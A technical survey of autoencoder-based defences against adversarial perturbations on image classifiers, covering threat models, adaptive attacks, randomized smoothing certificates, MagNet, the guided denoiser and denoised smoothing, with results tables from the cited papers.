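# Denoising and masked autoencoders as defences against adversarial perturbations

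## Adversarial perturbations, autoencoders and certified radii

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can usually change the label by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

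Since 2014 researchers have tried to defend against these perturbations with autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild an image. A denoising autoencoder learns to recover the clean image from a corrupted one, and a masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct an image from a small share of its pieces. Some defences put the autoencoder in front of the classifier as a filter. Others use the rebuilding task as pre-training, a first round of learning that needs no labels, and then turn the same network into the classifier. Some of these systems have held up only against the attacks their designers tried, while others come with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

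### The size of a perturbation

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can be written as a list x of d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the attacked image is x + δ.

Most papers measure δ by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every number in the image by at most ε, which papers usually write as a fraction of 255 because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot or many numbers slightly. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen,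 Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

Real attackers need not respect either limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this way of restricting the attacker highly limited and a poor match for real-world threats. They still defend it because it gives researchers a well-defined problem, and because a classifier that fails against small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

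### What the attacker knows

A limit on perturbation size is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions under which a defence is supposed to work. The other parts are the attacker's goal (any wrong label or a specific one) and the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the network and all its parameters. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit images and see the answers, or perhaps has some of the training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge by default, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A defender may still keep certain small secrets, such as fresh random noise drawn for each query, since the attacker can know the distribution without knowing the draw.

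With white-box access, the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value, moves the image a small step in the direction that increases the error, brings the perturbation back within the size limit if it exceeds it, and repeats.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters most when the defence has more than one part. Suppose a filter D cleans the image before a classifier f labels it, so the pipeline computes f(D(x)). An attack on the classifier alone finds a δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong, then submits x + δ to the pipeline. Because that δ is fitted to f alone, almost any processing by D may spoil it, and the defence will look strong. An adaptive attack looks for a δ that makes f(D(x + δ)) wrong, running PGD through the filter and classifier together. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*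 (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

The usual score in such tests is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Some defences leave the classifier's weaknesses in place but make its gradients useless to PGD. An attacker can get around this by estimating the gradients from queries or changing the error function. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting an image as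 safe only if it survives all of them, rather than calculating accuracy separately for each attack and reporting the lowest figure.

Researchers who try to evaluate their defences against adaptive attacks often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all of which had been evaluated with attempted adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. High robust accuracy therefore measures resistance only to the attacks tried so far.

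### The denoising autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which maps the input x to an internal representation, and a decoder, which maps that representation back to an output of the same shape as x. Training adjusts both to make the output resemble the input. If the representation is large enough, the autoencoder can achieve this by simply copying the input, which is useless.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, blocked the copying by damaging the input first. For each training example they picked a fixed proportion of the input values at random and set them to zero, giving a corrupted version x̃. The network received x̃ and had to output the original x. With f for the encoder and g for the decoder, training minimises

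average of L( x, g(f(x̃)) )

over the training images and the random corruptions. Their loss L was the cross-entropy between input and output, which treats each pixel value as the probability of a 1. The target is always the clean x, so copying x̃ no longer pays. To fill a hole the network has to use what it knows about how pixels go together.

Zeroing was one choice among many, and Vincent and colleagues noted that their approach does not depend on the kind of corruption. Gaussian noise, an independent random draw from a bell curve added to every value, came into use as well, and it is the kind that matters most for defence. The usual loss is then squared error. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, write it for a denoiser D as

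average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖₂², with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the 0–1 scale, and N(0, σ²I) means that the noise for each value is drawn independently.

The 2008 paper used denoising for pre-training, not for cleaning up images. The encoder first learns to undo corruption, then continues training on labelled data without the corruption step. Vincent et al., in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), reported that networks pre-trained this way learned edge detectors from patches of natural images, while ordinary autoencoders did not. The 2008 paper also describes denoising geometrically, in a way that makes it tempting to use the denoiser as a filter. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region in the space of all possible pixel values. Corruption moves an image off that region, and the denoiser learns to move it back.

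Early defences used denoisers to filter out adversarial perturbations, in the hope that they would reverse these changes to an image as they do random noise. Stronger attacks soon defeated these filters. Training on random noise does not prepare a denoiser well for perturbations that an attacker chooses and can tailor to the denoiser itself.

### The vision transformer and the masked autoencoder

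Convolutional networks, the standard for images until about 2020, are poorly suited to masking because they slide small filters over a regular grid, and masking removes most of the grid's cells. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a more suitable network, the vision transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. It cuts an image of H×W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P×P pixels. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 patches gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each.

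A linear map turns each patch into a vector (a token), and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention updates every token using information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. For classification, the network processes one extra token along with the patch tokens, and a final layer predicts the label from it. The common sizes are ViT-Base, with 12 blocks and 86 million parameters, and ViT-Large, with 24 blocks and 307 million. Because the network accepts sequences of any length and each token encodes its own position, it can process an image with some patches left out.

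He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, built the masked autoencoder on that property. One training step goes as follows. Cut the image into 196 patches and keep 49 of them, chosen uniformly at random. The other 147, or 75%, disappear. The encoder, a full-sized vision transformer, processes only the 49 visible patches. A small decoder then receives the 49 encoded tokens together with 147 copies of a single learned "mask token", each tagged with the position of a missing patch, and predicts the pixel values for the whole image. The loss is the mean squared error over the missing patches only:

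average over masked patches i of ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖₂²,

where xᵢ holds the true pixel values of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones (up to a constant factor for the number of pixels). After pre-training the decoder has done its job, and He and colleagues throw it away. The encoder gets a classification layer and continues training on labelled, complete images, a stage known as fine-tuning.

The 75% masking ratio is surprisingly high compared with the 15% or so of words that language models of this type hide. Images are repetitive, so a network can guess one missing patch from its neighbours by extending lines and textures. With three quarters of the picture gone, it has to recognise the objects to some extent. The effect is visible in linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear layer on top of it. A ViT-Large's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million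 training photographs in 1,000 classes, rose with the masking ratio from 54.6% to a peak of 73.5% at around 75%. Fine-tuning was less sensitive to the ratio, and values from 40% to 80% all worked well. At the default settings, the fine-tuned network reached 84.9%, against 82.5% for the same network trained from scratch.

One of their control experiments is relevant to robustness, although they did not run it for that reason. When they also fed the mask tokens to the encoder, linear-probing accuracy dropped by 14 points. They attribute the drop to training the encoder on inputs full of mask tokens and then using it on images with none. By the same reasoning, an encoder trained only on clean patches is poorly prepared for noisy ones, and the certified defences below depend on noisy images. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked Autoencoders Help Robust Classification*, responded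 by adding Gaussian noise to the image before masking it.

### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence relies on a proof of robustness rather than on tests against attacks. Most earlier proofs worked through a network layer by layer or bounded how fast its output could change, and none had scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on the network's internals. It turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise of level σ to the image many times, labels each noisy copy with f, and returns the most frequent label. Others had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it before Cohen and colleagues proved a tight one.

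Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for x + δ whenever the ℓ2 norm of δ is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) about 2.33. R is the certified radius. In practice one rarely bothers to estimate p_B. All the labels other than the winner share a probability of 1 − p_A, so the runner-up has at most that much, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the formula shrinks to

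R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

with p standing for p_A or any lower bound on it.

The proof compares noisy copies of x, which form a Gaussian cloud around x, with noisy copies of x + δ, which form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot give the same label to nearly all of one cloud and less than half of the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst possible f splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that f, the label's share of the shifted cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

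If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Against a perturbation of norm 1.0, the label keeps at least 63% of the vote, whatever the perturbation's direction. At norm 1.2, the worst-case share falls to 47%, so the label is no longer guaranteed. An attack at 1.2 may still fail, because a real network is seldom the worst possible f, but certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about f than these probabilities.

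The guarantee holds for any classifier f, however it was trained. For a given σ, the radius depends only on p, which measures how consistently f labels noisy images. At σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p of 0.6 gives only 0.13. If p is one half or less, there is no certificate. The noise is also much larger than the perturbations it guards against. In 150,528 dimensions, a Gaussian draw with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius in the example is 1.16.

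Smoothing works poorly on a classifier trained only on clean photographs. When Salman and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, they could certify only 4% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A ResNet-50 trained with noise augmentation (random noise added to the training images) reached 52% in the same comparison. Smoothing therefore turns the problem of resisting adversarial perturbations into one of recognising objects through random noise, which is the kind of task denoising networks are trained for.

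### Certificates from a finite vote

No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has four steps:

1. Label a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Label a much larger fresh batch of n noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, a number that the true p exceeds except with a small failure probability α, usually 0.001.
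4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Using a lower bound on p makes the certified radius slightly smaller. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies get the candidate label at σ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.987 and the radius is 1.11, whereas a true p of 0.99 would give 1.16. The guarantee is statistical only in that, for each image, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that sampling error makes the returned radius too large, and an attacker cannot influence that chance.

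Certifying one ImageNet image with n = 100,000 took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting a label without certifying it took about 0.15 seconds, because a hundred copies are usually enough to decide the vote. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the vote nearly even by pushing an image close to the edge of its certified radius. This often makes the prediction routine abstain, though it cannot make the routine return a wrong label.

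Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small sampling error, it is a lower bound on the classifier's true accuracy under perturbations of size up to r. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound, because a later attack may succeed on images where this one failed. The two can be compared only for the same norm and the same radius.

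Attacks are still useful in certified work. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify perturbed images generated during training, but doesn't by itself prove that the network is robust. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) generated the perturbations by attacking the smoothed classifier, then certified the result in the usual way. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The architecture and theorem were unchanged, so all of the gain came from a better base classifier.

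The number of samples also limits the radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the true p might still be slightly below 1, and the best available lower bound is α^(1/n). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001 this bound is 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Increasing n to 100,000 raises the limit only to 3.8σ.

The table sets these limits beside the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who used n = 100,000.

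| Noise level σ | Accuracy at r = 0 | Certified at r = 0.5 | at r = 1.0 | at r = 2.0 | at r = 3.0 | Largest possible radius, n = 10,000 | Largest possible radius, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.20 | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the limit, so a better network would not remove them. Wu and colleagues, who certified their ImageNet models with n = 10,000, also report zero at radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25 and at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, for every model they compared, including their own. Certifying a large radius requires a higher σ, but more noise hides more of the image. Accuracy on unperturbed images falls from 67% in the first row to 44% in the last. Papers usually report the best result at each radius across several noise levels, so a row of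 headline figures may describe several classifiers.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

These certificates are for the ℓ2 norm, while many attacks work under an ℓ∞ limit. If each of d values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, with equality when every value changes by the full ε. The largest ℓ∞ radius that an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees is therefore R/√d.

For a 224×224 colour image, √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 3, near the largest in the table, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 3/388 = 0.0077, or about 2/255, which is two brightness steps per value. An attacker allowed an ℓ∞ change of 4/255 can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twice the certified radius. A defence with a good ℓ2 certificate can therefore have no proof against an ℓ∞ attack that a defence in another paper is reported to withstand.

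The conversion also depends on image size. For the 32×32 colour images in CIFAR-10, the other common test set, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of roughly 2.3/255, compared with only 0.33/255 for a 224×224 image. However, Cohen and colleagues show that larger images stay recognisable under a higher σ, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, and a higher σ permits a larger ℓ2 radius.

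## Denoising autoencoders as filters in front of a classifier

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, were the first to put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier as a defence. They used four small classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. N100-100-10 has two hidden layers of 100 units each, N200-200-10 has two of 200, AE400-10 builds on an autoencoder with 400 units, and the fourth is a convolutional network. The classifiers mislabelled between 0.9% and 2% of the clean test images. An attack that searched for a small perturbation of each image raised the error rate to at least 99.6% on all four.

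They also recorded the distortion, a per-pixel measure of perturbation size. In their view, some perturbation will always fool a classifier, so a defence should aim to make the smallest successful one larger and easier to notice.

### Two filters for MNIST

Blurring the images helped a little. With a wide blur, the convolutional network's error on adversarial images fell from 100% to 43.8%, but its error on clean images rose from 0.9% to 4.0%.

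Two autoencoders did far better. The first had layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units and was trained to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to reproduce clean images unchanged. The second was an ordinary denoising autoencoder, trained on images with Gaussian noise and no adversarial images. For the classifier N100-100-10, the first autoencoder cut the error on adversarial images from 99.9% to 2.3%, close to the 1.8% error on clean images. The second cut it to 5.0% when trained with noise of σ = 0.1, and to 10.0% at σ = 0.5.

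The first filter also worked on perturbations made for other networks. After training on N100-100-10's adversarial images, it reduced the error on the convolutional network's adversarial images to 7.7%. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure that is easy to remove.

All of these perturbations came from attacks on the classifier alone. When Gu and Rigazio attacked the first filter and the classifier as one network, as an attacker who knew about the filter could, the distortion needed to fool the classifier fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for N100-100-10 and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional network. They report the same weakness in the filter trained on Gaussian noise, but give no distortion figures for it.

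| Network | Adversarial error, no filter | First filter | Gaussian-noise filter, σ = 0.1 | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, first filter and classifier | Distortion, Deep Contractive Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 99.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| N200-200-10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| AE400-10 | 99.6% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
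| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The attack is possible because gradients pass through the filter just as they do through the classifier's own layers, but this doesn't explain why the combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the filter had extra blind spots because it was trained without the classification objective. Its reconstruction loss weights errors in all directions equally, so a slight error in the direction that changes the label barely raises the training loss. An attacker can then search for inputs that produce that error.

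### The Deep Contractive Network

Their remedy was to drop the filter and train the classifier itself to respond less to small changes. The Deep Contractive Network adds a penalty to the usual classification loss L:

L(t, y) + λ‖∂y/∂x‖,

where t is the correct label, y the network's output and λ the weight of the penalty. The Jacobian ∂y/∂x is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel, so a small Jacobian means that the output changes slowly around the training image. Computing it for the whole network is expensive. Gu and Rigazio therefore penalised each layer's Jacobian with respect to the layer below. The full Jacobian is the product of these, so shrinking them tends to shrink it too, although the substitute also restricts the network more than necessary.

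The distortion needed to fool the four networks rose by between 8% and 27%, and their error on clean images rose by at most half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every image. Plain noise augmentation produced much of the same gain. For N200-200-10, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, compared with 0.102 for the penalty and 0.108 for both together.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) returned to filtering in *MagNet*, but trained their autoencoders without adversarial images so that the defence would not depend on a particular attack. They also added detectors that could reject an image.

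An autoencoder trained on ordinary images reconstructs such images well and unfamiliar ones badly. MagNet's basic detector therefore rejects an input x if the reconstruction error ‖x − D(x)‖ exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold using clean images, so that each MNIST detector would reject at most 0.1% of them. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's output probabilities for x and D(x) and reject the image if the two differ too much. An image that passes goes through an autoencoder called the reformer, which is meant to undo perturbations too small for the detectors to catch, and then to the classifier. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen trained the autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise with σ = 0.025.

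The MagNet paper counted a perturbed image as a success if the defence either rejected it or labelled it correctly, which is a more lenient measure than robust accuracy. On MNIST, the success rate was at least 99% against nine of ten attack settings and 92% against the tenth. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 76% to 100%, and was 93.7% against an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner that had reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8% with MagNet.

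In these tests the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Meng and Chen reported that accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker also took the reformer into account. They thought it very difficult to withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and proposed a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters. To make those parameters hard to guess, they trained eight reformers together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each test. A perturbation fitted to one reformer almost always failed against the other seven, so accuracy averaged about 81%. They compared the random choice to a cryptographic key, but choosing among eight reformers gives a key of only three bits.

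Meng and Chen's attacker had fitted each perturbation to a single reformer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested a stronger attacker under the same grey-box rules, one who trains separate copies of the defence, without access to the defender's own, and looks for perturbations that fool the copies. These perturbations fooled the defender's MagNet, including its detectors, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Each attack also had to produce a specific wrong label, whereas Meng and Chen had tested the easier goal of producing any wrong label.

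MagNet made the attacker's job slightly harder. The average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST (37%) and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10 (50%). That is better than Gu and Rigazio's filter, which had reduced the distortion needed, but the perturbations were still small.

Carlini and Wagner also examined APE-GAN, a similar filter trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from clean images. Their attack succeeded every time. On average, the filter moved the adversarial images further from the originals, increasing the distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

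Even an attacker unaware of MagNet could be more successful than Meng and Chen's tests suggested. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found MagNet weak against perturbations that keep the sum of the absolute changes small, a measure Meng and Chen did not use in their tests.

### The guided denoiser and error amplification

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) used ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and a standard classifier, Inception v3. They made 210,000 adversarial images from 30,000 photographs and trained two denoisers to minimise the pixel error. One was a convolutional denoising autoencoder, and the other was a U-Net, which connects each encoder stage directly to the matching decoder stage so that fine detail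 can bypass the narrow middle of the network. The U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image.

The U-Net produced much cleaner pixels, but this did not reliably lead to correct labels. For perturbations of 16/255 aimed at Inception v3, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without a filter. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-Net, yet accuracy reached 36.7%, though it also blurred clean images enough to lower accuracy on them by 18 points.

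Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's responses to the clean image and the filtered adversarial image, layer by layer. The difference was small at the input and grew with every layer. By the top layer, it was nearly as large as for the unfiltered adversarial image, and much larger than the difference caused by random noise. They called this growth the error amplification effect.

They then changed what the denoiser had to match. With x for the clean image, x* for the adversarial one and f_l for the classifier's response at layer l, the guided denoiser D minimises

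‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

while the classifier's parameters stay fixed. Their preferred version uses the logits, the scores that the classifier computes just before turning them into probabilities. This goes some way towards answering Gu and Rigazio's objection, since the filter's training now depends on the classifier it protects.

The table shows accuracy on clean images, on images perturbed to attack Inception v3, and on images perturbed to attack Inception v4, which was not used in training. Ensemble adversarial training, the strongest published defence for large images at the time, trains the classifier on images perturbed to attack several networks.

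| Defence | Clean | Aimed at v3, 4/255 | Aimed at v3, 16/255 | Aimed at v4, 4/255 | Aimed at v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, guided by logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

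A filter guided by Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one guided by the ResNet itself. A related version won the defence track of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It scored 0.953, and the runner-up among the 107 teams scored 0.924.

The guided denoiser's outputs contained more pixel-level noise than the adversarial images it received. Liao and colleagues concluded that it removes part of the adversarial perturbation and adds one of its own that moves the classifier's output back towards the correct class.

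They called the attacks on Inception v3 white-box, but they concede in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call them oblivious, because the attacker doesn't know about the filter. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) applied standard PGD to the denoiser and classifier together. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the smaller of the two in the table, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack could produce any chosen label for every image. They add that Uesato and colleagues had already found the defence ineffective. They also dismiss security against oblivious attacks, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

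Guidance from the classifier was therefore not enough. *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019) attributes the failure to the training images, a fixed set made in advance against ordinary classifiers with no denoiser in front. The denoiser was not trained on the perturbations an attacker would make once it was in place. The paper instead trains its own autoencoder adversarially and reports that this filter withstands adaptive PGD attacks.

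### Weaknesses of the filter itself

A later experiment shows that most of the weakness can lie in the filter. The autoencoder in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) learns to keep the classifier's output probabilities the same before and after filtering. White-box attacks on the combined filter and classifier cut accuracy to almost 0% on every dataset tested. Without the filter, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 90.6% or 92.3% of the same perturbed images correctly, depending on the attack. It labelled 93.2% of clean images correctly, so nearly all of the errors came from what the filter did to the perturbed images. The paper's detector, which compares the classifier's outputs with and without the filter, still flagged most of the attacked images on MNIST.

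Chow, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, combined several denoising autoencoders trained on different kinds of noise. In their example of one CIFAR-10 image under six attacks, a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise restored the right label three times, and one trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) did so five times. Their defence takes a majority vote over the denoised versions and flags the image if there is no majority. They considered only black-box attackers, so their results do not show how the ensemble would fare against someone who attacked all of its members together, as Carlini and Wagner did with their copies of MagNet.

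Purification means removing possible perturbations from an image at test time. Much of the later work on it uses diffusion models, which are image generators that remove noise over many steps. *NADD* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet, a record for diffusion-based purification. Other filters rebuild the image from masked patches or use randomized smoothing to prove robustness.

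### Filters from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to propose stand-alone denoisers, many with tests that resemble those of 2017. *Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a denoiser built from transformer layers that process the image alongside its wavelet components, which separate fine detail from coarse structure. The classifier is then retrained on denoised images. Retraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 74.8% to 83.3%, compared with 92.1% for the undefended classifier on clean images. The paper describes no attack that runs through the denoiser, so these figures don't establish how accurate the classifier would be under an adaptive attack.

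Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, put a very small convolutional autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. Despite the title, they trained the autoencoder only to reproduce clean images, without adding noise to the inputs. They tested the system on 999 photographs of vehicles and scored the boxes by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the boxes are correctly labelled and accurately placed.

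The attack lowered mAP from 0.289 to 0.164, and the filter raised it to 0.170, recovering about a twentieth of the loss. The filter helped more when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by only 50%, raising the score from 0.278 to 0.308. When the required overlap was 75%, the filter lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160, probably because the autoencoder blurs the edges that determine a box's position. Song and colleagues did not report a score for filtered clean images, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the attack and how much from blurring.

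The perturbation in this test was Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. Song and colleagues generated it with one fixed group of settings and without gradients from YOLOv5 or the filter. They acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. The experiment measures recovery from only one kind of patterned noise, and that recovery is slight.

The radio filter is more capable. A receiver often has to work out how a signal encodes its data before it can read it, and neural networks that do this are open to adversarial perturbations too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, defended a classifier that distinguishes 24 types of encoding. Their denoiser, a small transformer, trains on mixtures of a clean signal x and Gaussian noise ε,

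x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε,

and learns to predict x from x_t and t. It is in effect a denoising autoencoder for many noise levels at once. At test time it receives the incoming signal with no noise added, together with a fixed value of t that sets how noisy it should assume the signal to be.

At t = 0.70, the denoiser alters the signal so heavily that accuracy on clean signals is only 37.7%. At t = 0.90, clean accuracy is 80.4%, but more of the adversarial perturbation survives. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85, where accuracy is 70.0% on clean signals and between 37% and 42% under PGD, depending on the size of the perturbation. Compared with a classifier adversarially trained on PGD, their method improved accuracy under PGD by at least a fifth, and training took 1.2 GPU-hours instead of 14.7.

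Liu and colleagues stress that the defender needs no knowledge of the attack. They do not say whether the attacker knows of the defence, and they describe no attack computed against the denoiser and classifier together. One result suggests that the attacks ignored the denoiser. AutoAttack combines four attacks and normally leaves robust accuracy no higher than PGD does, but here it left accuracy higher at all five perturbation sizes (46.7% against 42.3% at the smallest, for example). This would make sense if both attacks were fitted to the classifier alone, since a perturbation that fools the classifier more effectively is not necessarily more likely to survive the filter.

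If so, the figures measure how well the denoiser removes perturbations made for an unprotected receiver, which may be a realistic case for a radio link whose defences are secret. The comparison with adversarial training would also be uneven, because an adversarially trained classifier has no separate filter, so PGD on that classifier already tests the whole defence.

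## Denoised smoothing with a separate denoiser

The filters described so far had to undo whatever perturbation an attacker chose. In randomized smoothing, a denoiser has an easier task because it only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds. A denoiser D cleans each noisy copy of the image, an ordinary classifier f labels the result, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. Salman and colleagues named this method denoised smoothing and describe it as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising.

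The guarantee comes from the vote. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also covers the combination f(D(·)). Even if an attacker knows every parameter of D and f and runs PGD through both, as Athalye and Carlini did with the guided denoiser, no perturbation smaller than the certified radius will change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

The defender can also spot a bad denoiser before any attack. A bad denoiser lowers p, the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, so the certificate shrinks or disappears.

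### PixelDP

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues put a denoising autoencoder in front of an ImageNet classifier, a year before Cohen and colleagues proved the tight smoothing theorem. The proof behind Lecuyer and colleagues' defence, PixelDP, comes from differential privacy, a framework for protecting personal data. A differentially private computation includes enough randomness that changing one record in a database hardly changes the distribution of its results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

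A randomised classifier A meets their condition for perturbations up to size L if, for every image x, every δ with a norm of at most L and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^a · P(A(x + δ) in S) + b.

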